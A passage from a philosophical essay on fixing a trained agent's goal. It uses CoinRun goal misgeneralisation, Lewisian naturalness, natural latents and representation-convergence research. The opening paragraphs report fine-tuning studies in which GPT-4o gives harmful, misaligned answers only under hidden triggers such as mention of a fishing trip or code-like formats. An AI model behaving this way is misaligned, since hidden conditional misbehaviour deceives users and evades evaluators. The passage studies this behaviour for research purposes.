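Training can also reach conditional solutions. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares four defences against emergent misalignment, one of which is mixing in harmless examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared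 with none for a road trip. In another experiment, where 20% of the training data was insecure code, asking for answers in a format that resembled code raised the rate of misaligned answers from under 0.4% to 22.3%.

These results don't show that gerrymandered goals are easy to learn when a simpler goal would earn as much reward. A model that was harmful everywhere would have fitted the harmless recipes badly, so the data favoured a model that was harmful only under some condition. The imaginary CoinRun levels with a mark in the corner of the screen were similar, because a cue and a history of rewards both supported a goal with two halves. The data didn't settle how far the condition should extend, and the model extended it from fish recipes to fishing trips and careers in the maritime industry.

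The phenomenon may be less stable than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but that the apparent improvement was largely an effect of response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for such broad generalisation is still contested. So the language-model evidence supports the idea that general solutions are often easier to learn, but doesn't yet explain why.

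### From training to the finished network

Ease of learning helps predict what training will produce. If 90 of 100 agents from one procedure prefer the gem, we should expect the next one to prefer it too, and an observer could use odds of 9 to 1 as a prior. But these frequencies don't determine what a particular agent prefers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. That preference was evidently hard to learn under this procedure, but the agent's behaviour showed that it had learned it.

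A follower of Lewis can accept that, because fit can outweigh naturalness on Lewis's view too. Ties are a more serious problem. P(f) is the probability of a function from screens to moves. If wanting to go right and wanting a coin that is still out of sight halfway along a level lead to the same moves on every screen, they give one function with one probability. Training reached a network that fits both descriptions, so we can't ask which of the two it reached more easily.

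We could try to measure how easy each goal is to learn by using it as the reward for new networks and counting the steps they need to master it. The answer would depend on the levels. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, rewarding the coin and rewarding arrival at that end amount to nearly the same training. If coins are scattered about, networks rewarded for coins have to learn to find them, so "go right" would probably take fewer steps. This would rank the goals for a given kind of learner and a given set of levels. But the ranking would describe how other networks learn from other rewards, and we would still have to explain why that should determine which goal this network has, since its weights are already fixed.

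## Whether naturalness relative to a network can fix what its goal is

Lewis considered and rejected the idea that thinkers make properties natural. On this view, which he called a psychologistic theory of naturalness, some properties are natural because our mental states turn out to be about them rather than others. Lewis objected that the theory requires us to interpret those states before we know which properties are natural. Too many interpretations fit a subject for us to choose one without that knowledge, so the theory is circular.

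Lewis concluded that interpretation needs an "independent, objective distinction" among properties, and that the constraint has to concern the content of a thought and not the thinker. Both network-relative measures concern the thinker. One depends on how briefly we can state a goal in terms of the network's features, and the other on how easily networks of that kind learn the goal. Lewis's objection is much more serious for the measure based on features.

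### What a feature represents

Suppose researchers find a unit in the CoinRun agent's network that is active whenever a coin is on the screen. If the unit represents coins, "reach the coin" has a short description in terms of the network's features. But someone could say that the unit represents coins until deployment and buzzsaws afterwards, and that it has been making mistakes since then. Any theory that allows features to misrepresent things has to explain why this isn't misrepresentation. The obvious explanation is that "coins until deployment and buzzsaws afterwards" is gerrymandered. But that uses naturalness to decide what the feature represents, when we wanted to use the features to define naturalness.

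We could use Lewis's objective naturalness to interpret the features, and then use the interpreted features to measure how natural each goal is. This is consistent, but it still relies on objective naturalness, the measure the network was supposed to replace.

We could instead measure naturalness without saying what the network's features represent, by counting how many labelled screens a simple probe needs before it can detect whether a coin is present. The fewer it needs, the more natural the property is for that network. This isn't circular, because the labels come from the game program. But it only measures how easily we can read a property from the network's activity, and the network may never use that property.

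Schwarz thinks Lewis was too quick to dismiss relative measures as circular. Some English sentences are so long and complicated that nobody could use them, so our habits of use don't settle what they mean. Schwarz suggests that the grammar simplest to express in English could settle it. The statement of that grammar won't contain any of the unusable sentences, so we would be relying only on English that already has a meaning. A network's features could help to fix its goal in the same way, but only if something else had already fixed what the features represent.

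### Learning described without content

We can measure how many steps a network needs to master a reward, or how often random weights produce a certain function from screens to moves, without saying what anything in the network is about. Measuring naturalness by ease of learning therefore need not be circular, though it does change Lewis's theory.

Two networks of different designs could have the same training levels and rewards and make the same move on every possible screen, even if one design learns to seek coins more easily and the other learns to go right more easily. If ease of learning breaks ties, these two agents can have different goals even though they would behave identically on every level. Lewis's theory already allows a subject's kind to matter, because a state's causal role depends partly on what the state typically does in other members of the kind, which is why the defective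 calculator still has a number in its register. But he didn't let the subject's kind determine which contents are eligible.

We would need experiments to find out what is easy to learn, but that isn't a problem. Lewis thought it was a priori that eligible contents have an advantage, but he left it to physics to discover which properties are natural. A defender of ease of learning can likewise claim a priori that goals should be easy for the kind of learner in question, and then run experiments to find out which ones are. The a priori part is harder to defend here than in Lewis's theory, because natural properties make things similar and give them their causal powers regardless of who is thinking about them, whereas the number of steps other networks need to learn a goal is a fact about those networks.

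### Objective naturalness alone

A strict follower of Lewis would ignore both network-relative measures. That excludes the switching goal but does not clearly decide between the coin and the right-hand direction, because counting terms in the language of physics gave "go right" only a small and doubtful advantage. But Lewis also says that a property is more natural if it belongs only to things with clear boundaries. He compares a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce. Bruce is easier to refer to because the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly where Bruce ends, while little changes at the edge of the chunk.

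A coin on the screen is more like Bruce, because its colour changes abruptly at its edge, whereas the region to the right of the agent has no such boundary. This favours the coin, but Lewis gives no rule for weighing it against length of definition. If there is still a correct answer, the agent's goal might depend on a comparison that nobody knows how to make.

Schwarz objects to hidden facts of this kind about meaning. Suppose someone introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If naturalness could override the definition, "poiu" might mean only the members of the administration, without any speaker knowing it. Schwarz thinks this could not happen on a theory that bases meaning on what speakers intend and expect of each other. A game-playing network has no such intentions for naturalness to override, so a hidden fact about its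 goal is less absurd. But such a fact would not help an engineer correct the agent's behaviour.

### Magnets that don't override judgement

Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, gives naturalness a limited role in fixing reference. "Gold" refers to the element, and not to the element and fool's gold together, partly because the element is more natural. But speakers who learn the chemistry also judge that fool's gold isn't gold, so being a fairly natural kind seems to be part of what they meant by the word all along. Weak reference magnetism is Chalmers's name for the view that naturalness helps fix reference only by being part of what speakers mean.

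Naturalness seems to matter more to the reference of some words than others, and the differences follow speakers' own attitudes. Speakers expect "mass" to pick out something natural, but they expect this less of "weight" and very little of "Canberra". This pattern would be surprising if naturalness affected reference regardless of what speakers thought. If that kind of magnetism were strong enough, it could even make "Europe" refer to a rectangle, because a rectangle is simpler than the continent's real outline, and nearly everyone would then be wrong about where Europe's borders are. Chalmers sees little reason to accept such a view.

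Naturalness may still have a limited role that doesn't depend on speakers' theories. A malfunction might dispose someone who means addition by "plus" to answer 5 when asked for 65 + 78. Chalmers allows that this person may still mean addition partly because addition is so natural. On this intermediate view, naturalness never overrides an informed, fully rational judgement, but it can override irrational ones and settle cases that a speaker's dispositions leave open.

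The CoinRun agent makes no judgements about what its goal is, so naturalness could play only this limited role in its case. That is enough to exclude the switching goal, but not to choose between the coin and the right-hand direction unless one of them is clearly more natural.

Chalmers mentions that we could also deal with the malfunctioning adder by appealing to what the person *should* infer. Similarly, if the agent should have gone for the moved coin, then running past it was a malfunction, and its goal may have been the coin all along. The obvious source for this "should" is the reward the agent received in training, but then every departure from the rewarded goal would count as a malfunction, and goal misgeneralization would be impossible by definition.

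### Charity without a general constraint

Schwarz would replace Lewis's general principle about naturalness with a collection of specific ones, such as that people don't have a basic desire for a saucer of mud. He thinks a theory that explains what it is for a state to have content shouldn't refer to the contents of our own states. He therefore prefers these specific principles, which don't refer to them, to the principle that other people want roughly what we want.

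We would need a different list for trained networks, but experiments could supply some of it. The agents that Brown and Young trained on coloured shapes generalised in regular ways, so the list might include the principle that agents rewarded for reaching red crosses usually come to want crosses more than red things. For CoinRun, one candidate principle would be that agents want whatever triggered the reward, which favours the coin as the goal. Another would be that agents rewarded only at one end of a level want to go towards that end, which favours going right as the goal. The tests with moved coins support the second.

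This seems to me the most practical of the proposals, but we can learn such principles only from cases where the agents' behaviour distinguishes one goal from another. If an agent that wants coins but can't see them would make the same moves as an agent that wants to go right, we can't learn from experiments of this kind which principle applies, and we would have to stipulate one.

### The interpreter's standards

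Another option is to measure naturalness by the interpreter's own sense of similarity. Schwarz doesn't think it hopeless to use our subjective notion of naturalness in an account of mental content. This approach works better for networks than for people, because what an engineer thinks about doesn't depend on what the CoinRun agent wants. If we used it for everyone, we would have to explain the engineer's thoughts by a further interpreter's sense of similarity, and so on.

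Both simple goals seem natural to most of us, so this measure might not help us choose between them either. It might also give different results for different people. A player who thinks of CoinRun as a game about coins might find "reach the coin" more natural, while an engineer who has watched a hundred agents run past coins might find "go right" more natural. Each would be correct by their own standard. We could accept that goals are relative to interpreters, but then there is no further fact about the agent's goal for the player and the engineer to disagree about.

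### Natural latents

The choice of measure would matter less if all the measures gave the same ranking. Some researchers hope they will, because the world makes some concepts useful to almost any learner. If so, the properties that are natural relative to a network would tend to be those that really are natural.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give one version of this idea a mathematical form. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain what they observe by different hidden variables, or latents. A latent Λ is natural over the two parts if it meets two conditions:

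- Mediation: once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either part alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. We can measure it in any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk by examining a distant one.

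Suppose Alice and Bob each use a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to translate her latent into Bob's terms, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If we can work out Alice's latent from either part, X₁ or X₂, then the parts share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts share, so it must contain that information too. The guarantee also requires redundancy, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

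The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only nearly met. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly. The more common side nearly satisfies redundancy, since knowing one batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

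Natural latents don't always exist. According to the informal introduction *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, three flips of a biased coin have none, because we can't work out the bias from a single flip.

That introduction also explains why people might need something like natural latents to talk. There are 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte images. If any way of sorting them into dogs and non-dogs were a candidate meaning for "dog", a child would need about that many labelled examples to learn the word. In practice, one to five are usually enough. So people must already have a short list of candidate meanings before they see any labelled examples. This resembles Lewis's argument that most classes aren't eligible, except that the short list comes from statistical patterns that different people can each notice rather than from the language of physics.

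The definition of a natural latent refers only to probabilities, not to what anyone's thoughts are about, so it isn't circular in the way that worried Lewis. The definition also counts against the switching goal, which fails the redundancy condition because no part of a CoinRun screen shows which half of the goal applies.

But suppose the engineers had put the date in every corner of the screen. Natural latents are unique only up to isomorphism, so two variables that carry the same information count as the same latent. In an ideal gas, for example, temperature and pressure together carry the same information as pressure and density. Likewise, if we know the date, we can work out whether an emerald is green or blue from whether it is grue or bleen, and vice versa. "Colour and date" and "grueness and date" are therefore the same latent. The theorem identifies the information that learners will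 share, but it doesn't determine how they should divide that information into concepts, which was Goodman's problem.

### Do networks converge?

Experiments on large networks give some evidence about whether different learners form similar concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if some learned from pictures and others from text. They suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

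To test this, researchers give pictures to a vision network and the pictures' captions to a language network. For each item, they find the k other items that each network represents most similarly, and they count how many appear on both lists:

score = (number of neighbours on both lists) / k

They then average this over all the items. A score of 0.1 with k = 10 means that, on average, the networks share one of an item's ten neighbours.

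Network size can distort such comparisons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers, so a researcher who reports the best match has more chances of finding a high one. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The networks were still significantly similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart they were.

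The remaining agreement may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared items' ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and a language network. In a collection of 1,024 items, the two networks had an average of 1.35 neighbours in common. With 15 million items, the average was 0.08. If a small collection contains only one other car, both networks may match a picture of a car with it. In a large collection, the vision network can match the picture with a car in the same pose, while the language network matches it with a caption about the same model. Some decline is unsurprising, because ten neighbours are a much smaller share of a larger collection. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the drop at least partly to this, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion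 to the collection. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared networks within and across the two kinds of data:

| Networks compared | Captions | Neighbours in common, out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision and language | Short, noisy ones from Wikipedia | 1.4 at the best pair of layers |
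| Vision and language | Cleaner or more detailed ones | More than 3 for the best pairs of networks |
| Two vision networks | None needed | Up to 5.4 |
| Two language networks | Wikipedia | About 5 |

With detailed captions, language networks that did better on a general knowledge test also agreed more with a vision network (a correlation of 0.66). Their scores on a mathematical reasoning test did not correlate significantly with agreement. So the trend that Huh and colleagues reported continues in newer networks when the captions are good enough, but networks trained on different kinds of data are still much less alike than networks trained on the same kind.

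Other recent work is more favourable to the hypothesis. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the directions from one item to another are largely similar across 44 vision and language networks, even where the items' positions differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

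That last question matters most for Lewis, because agreement between networks could have causes other than real similarities in the world. People chose what to photograph and what to describe in the captions, so two networks trained on this material may agree because both have learned what people find worth noticing. Similar designs can also make networks agree. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more similar before training (0.864 on a common measure) than after it (0.612), and attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure depends on network size, so the scores need some caution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that networks could share a statistical model of their observations without this showing what the underlying reality is like.

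The case closest to a game-playing agent is a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found that learning to predict could make different vision components develop similar representations. However, transformers converged with each other, while ResNet, an older design, diverged from them. This case still differs from CoinRun, where a small network learns moves from rewards. Given the mixed results of the search for coin features, we can't assume that every CoinRun agent converges on the concept of a coin.

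### When both concepts are good ones

If convergence were strong and reflected the world's real structure, a network's features would be useful evidence of which properties are objectively natural. Lewis could accept this, because the features wouldn't make those properties natural. Convergence would also help with the problem that different dictionaries of features give different lengths, since we would have a reason to prefer the features that many learners share.

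We still couldn't tell whether the agent wants the coin or wants to go right, because a good model of the game would contain both. Either the left or right half of a small area of the screen is usually enough to show what kind of object is there. Once we know that it's a coin, we can learn little more about one half from the other, so the kind of object is roughly a natural latent over the two halves. Now suppose we record two distant patches of scenery, each on two successive screens. When the agent moves right, both patches slide left by the same amount, so we can work out the movement from either. Once we know the movement, we can learn little more about one patch from the other, so movement is roughly a natural latent too.

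The uniqueness theorem doesn't settle the choice between these latents, because it applies only to latents over the same parts of the world. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* has a similar example with two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. Pressure is natural across the pair, while temperature, pressure and density together are natural within each piston. It makes no sense to ask which of these is the real natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell say that people who want to communicate still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. Interpreting an agent's goal involves similar work.

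Convergence would be even less help in the original training levels. The coin was always next to the end wall, so anyone who knew the position of one knew the position of the other, and under the theorem the two positions count as the same latent. Levels with moved coins separate them, but then both are good concepts and we still have no ranking between them.

Agents that share concepts can also want different things. A coin-seeker and a coin-avoider both need to detect coins, and they might have the same coin feature. We would learn from convergence which concepts are available for stating an agent's goal, but not which of them the goal involves.

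### Why the most natural interpretation?

Even if everyone agreed on a ranking, we could still ask why the most natural interpretation should be correct. Schwarz raises this question about grammars. Several grammars may give every sentence the right truth conditions while assigning different things to the words. We could stipulate that the real grammar assigns the most natural things, but Schwarz asks why we shouldn't choose the second-most natural, or the least natural. In his reply to Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, he adds that linguists might just as well prefer whatever is simplest to work with, and asks what problem objective naturalness would solve.

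Lewis's answer for thoughts follows his account of laws. A regularity is a law because it belongs to the best system, so it's no surprise that laws tend to be simple. The best interpretation is likewise correct by definition, so nobody has to explain why the contents of our thoughts are natural.

Let an agent's "goal-two" be the goal that the second-best interpretation assigns to it. If "go right" ranks first and the switching goal second, the agent's goal is to go right and its goal-two is to switch. Lewis can say that the word "goal" refers to the first, but that doesn't answer Schwarz's question of why we should care about goals rather than goals-two.

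In 2018, the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta raised a more general challenge that puts Lewis's answer to Putnam back in question. He imagines people whose concepts are related to ours as "grue" is to "green". They have their own counterpart of naturalness, which favours grue-like properties, and their own counterpart of value, by which it is better to theorise in terms of those properties. We think they are missing the real similarities between things, and they have a matching complaint about us. If nothing favours our side over theirs, the distinction that Lewis called objective starts to look like merely our preference.

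I think the best reply starts from what a goal ascription is for. "Go right" explains a thousand runs by something they have in common. The switching goal explains the runs before deployment one way and the runs after it another, although nothing in the network changed and nothing on the screen showed the date. This gives us a reason to prefer the first explanation beyond our having decided to use the word "goal" for it. Dasgupta's imaginary people may prefer the second by their own standards, and we may have no argument to persuade them. But that someone could have such concepts doesn't make the similarity between the runs depend on us, any more than an electron's charge depends on whether anyone has a word for it.

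This reply works when the best interpretation is much better than the second-best, but it is weaker when the two are nearly as good. Suppose "go right" were one term shorter than "reach the coin", and both explained the agent's behaviour by something its runs had in common. We would have little reason to insist that the shorter one was the agent's goal. Schwarz's question has no good answer in this case, and it seems better to accept that the agent's goal is indeterminate.

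A defender of network-relative naturalness can also argue that a network's own similarities are more useful than those of fundamental physics for predicting and explaining how that kind of network generalises. Brown and Young's table of similarities, for example, helps explain why an agent that learned to reach red crosses goes for a blue cross and not a red ring. But the CoinRun network's similarities explain the agent's moves equally well whether we say it wants to go right or wants coins it can't see.
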